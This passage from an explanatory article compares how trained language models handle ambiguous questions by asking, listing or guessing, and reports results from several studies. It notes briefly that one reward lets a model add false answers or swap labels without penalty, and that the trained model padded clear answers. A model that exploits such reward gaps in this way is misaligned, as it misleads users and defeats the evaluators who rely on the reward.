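Suppose A contains both dates for the Harry Potter film. A model gets a reward of 1/2 for giving only one of them and 1 for giving both. It still gets 1 if it adds a third, false date, because the reward for ambiguous questions doesn't penalize extra answers. On a clear question, a model that gives the right answer plus one extra answer gets 1/2.

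The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on conversations about passages (the Abg-CoQA dataset) and on requests for database queries (Ambrosia). The table shows how often each model found every correct answer to an ambiguous question and what share of its answers to clear questions was right.

| Model | Conversations: found every answer | Conversations: right answers to clear questions | Databases: found every answer | Databases: right answers to clear questions |
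|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted to write pairs | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking, prompted to write pairs | 50.4% | 47.2% | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned to write answers only | 20.3% | 70.6% | 66.4% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning on pairs | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

Reinforcement learning helped the small model find more of the correct answers than a model almost 60 times its size. The small model also generalized fairly well to a database benchmark it hadn't trained on, where it found every answer to 49.1% of the ambiguous questions.

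However, the database task was the only one in which the model learned not to give extra answers to clear questions. In conversations, it found the right answer to 90.9% of the clear questions, but only 40.7% of the answers it gave were right. It must often have written two or more answers when one was enough. The paper argues that in critical applications, giving extra readings is safer than silently picking a wrong one. For everyday questions, a user would have to sort through needless alternatives most of the time.

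The reward doesn't depend on the labels, so the model could swap the labels for the husband and the son and still get the full reward. Three people checked 172 pairs of labels and answers from 60 ambiguous questions, and found that the label fitted the answer in about 91% of them. Some labels were useless, though, such as one that stated only that the question was ambiguous.

The paper also concludes that lists work better than clarifying questions, because its system's answers were closer to the reference answers than those of an earlier system trained to ask (83.0% versus 75.1% similarity). But the two systems started from different models, Qwen3 4B and the older Zephyr 7B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of listing instead of asking.

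### Letting users set the price of a question

People differ in how much they mind questions and long answers, and the same person may want something different while driving. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained one model to adapt to such preferences. Its prompt states a price α for each clarifying question and a price β for each word of the final answer. The reward is

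R = F1 − α × questions − β × words

where F1 measures how well the user's final answer matches the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Asking pays if it raises the expected F1 by more than α, and listing pays if it raises F1 by more than β times the number of extra words. The researchers illustrate this with a question about Harry Potter. The model should ask when questions are cheap, list two answers when words are cheap, and guess when both are expensive.

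A copy of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, played the user and knew which reading was intended. Another copy played the assistant, which could ask one question at most and then give either one answer or several. In each round of training, the researchers did the following:

1. They sampled 192 conversations per question, with α set to 0, 2 or 20 and β to 0.1, 0.7 or 5.
2. For each pair of prices, they found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the question's readings.
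3. They kept the best conversation that used this sequence for each reading, and fine-tuned the assistant on its own turns.

After three rounds, they compared the trained assistant with untrained versions on AmbigQA and on PACIFIC, the set of questions about financial tables. The results below are for ambiguous questions, averaged over all the penalty settings.

| Assistant | AmbigQA: F1 | AmbigQA: reward | PACIFIC: F1 | PACIFIC: reward |
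|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 14.3 | 1.3 | 52.3 | 42.4 |
| Always asks | 16.3 | −9.6 | 62.7 | 45.5 |
| Always lists | 15.7 | −46.5 | 54.6 | −21.4 |
| Untrained, given the prices | 16.2 | −34.5 | 55.3 | 11.5 |
| Trained, given the prices | 19.9 | 6.6 | 65.7 | 54.3 |

Lists received low rewards mostly because of the penalties the researchers chose. At 5 points per word, a 20-word list loses 100 points, as much as a perfect answer can earn. F1 better measures what the user gains. On PACIFIC, always asking raised F1 by 10.4 points, while always listing raised it by only 2.4. On AmbigQA, neither helped much, probably because such a small model often doesn't know the answer to any interpretation of the question.

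After training, the model asked less as the penalty for questions rose and listed answers less as the penalty for words rose. At penalties it hadn't seen in training, its behaviour fell smoothly between what it did at the neighbouring ones. The untrained model instead asked more on AmbigQA when the penalty for questions rose. Having it reason about the penalties first raised its reward, but it still didn't adjust its behaviour to them.

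Part of the improvement is unrelated to ambiguity. Compared with direct answering, F1 on clear questions also rose, from 35.6 to 41.3 on AmbigQA and from 71.5 to 79.5 on PACIFIC, so the model evidently learned to answer better too. Asking carried no penalty in a third of the settings, which may help explain why the model asked for clarification on as many as 26.5% of the clear AmbigQA questions.

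A product couldn't use this yet, for two reasons. First, users don't think of their patience as points per word, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring those values from people's behaviour to later work. Second, the conversation ends as soon as the assistant answers, so the simulated user can never object to a wrong guess. This means L′ always equals L in the earlier comparison, and the model can't learn how useful it is to state an assumption.

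### What people seem to prefer

The simulated users in that experiment had no preferences apart from the prices, and the people who judged the paired answers checked only whether the labels fitted. Neither study shows whether people prefer a question, a list or a guess.

OpenAI's release notes contain some indirect evidence. In January 2026, the company shortened its models' thinking time after observing that users preferred faster responses. In March, it reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, citing user feedback. In May, it made another model's answers shorter and less reliant on bullet points. These changes suggest that many people dislike waiting and reading qualifications, which would raise c, s and d. But the notes include no figures, and users who complain about caveats may not know which wrong guesses the caveats prevented.

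Preferences also vary between people. Zhang and colleagues studied disputed chatbot comparisons and found that the amount of detail was the most common cause of disagreement, so a list of answers that suits one person will probably annoy another.

An experiment could directly measure how long people take to reach the right result on a task with an underspecified question, with the type of reply varied at random. Participants would need to bring their own questions, because someone who has just read a description of the intended meaning will more easily notice when a reply doesn't match it.

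### When silence is the best choice

Choosing silently makes sense when nearly everyone who asks a question means the same thing by it. Astronauts landed on the Moon six times, but someone who asks for the date of the Moon landing almost certainly means the first, and few users would want to hear about the other five.

The benefit of choosing silently is small, though, and depends on the model judging the odds well. With the earlier figures, silence can save at most 0.1 minutes. If the model is 99% sure of a reading that only 80% of askers have in mind, the average loss is 1.0 minutes with silence and 0.4 with a stated assumption. Caution is warranted because most of the ambiguous questions in the small check by Min and colleagues had no obvious favourite among their readings.

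Context can also settle the reading. If the user has been discussing the 1982 film, the model shouldn't need to ask which Annie they mean. Memories from earlier conversations are less reliable, since someone who once asked about the San Francisco Giants may have been helping a child with homework. Cornelißen reports that, under OpenAI's October 2026 rules, a model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and preferences it infers from context must never override explicit instructions.

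A model has the strongest reason to choose silently when a program reads its output. Software that expects a date may crash if it receives a sentence about premieres, and a clarifying question is useless if nobody can answer it. Even then, the model can often record its choice where it won't disrupt the program, as in OpenAI's example of a comment in the translated code. If the program accepts several labelled answers, it could also run each version of a database query and compare the results. The rights form that Gemini filled in had room for only one exhibition date, but Gemini could still have told the person who requested the form which event it had chosen.
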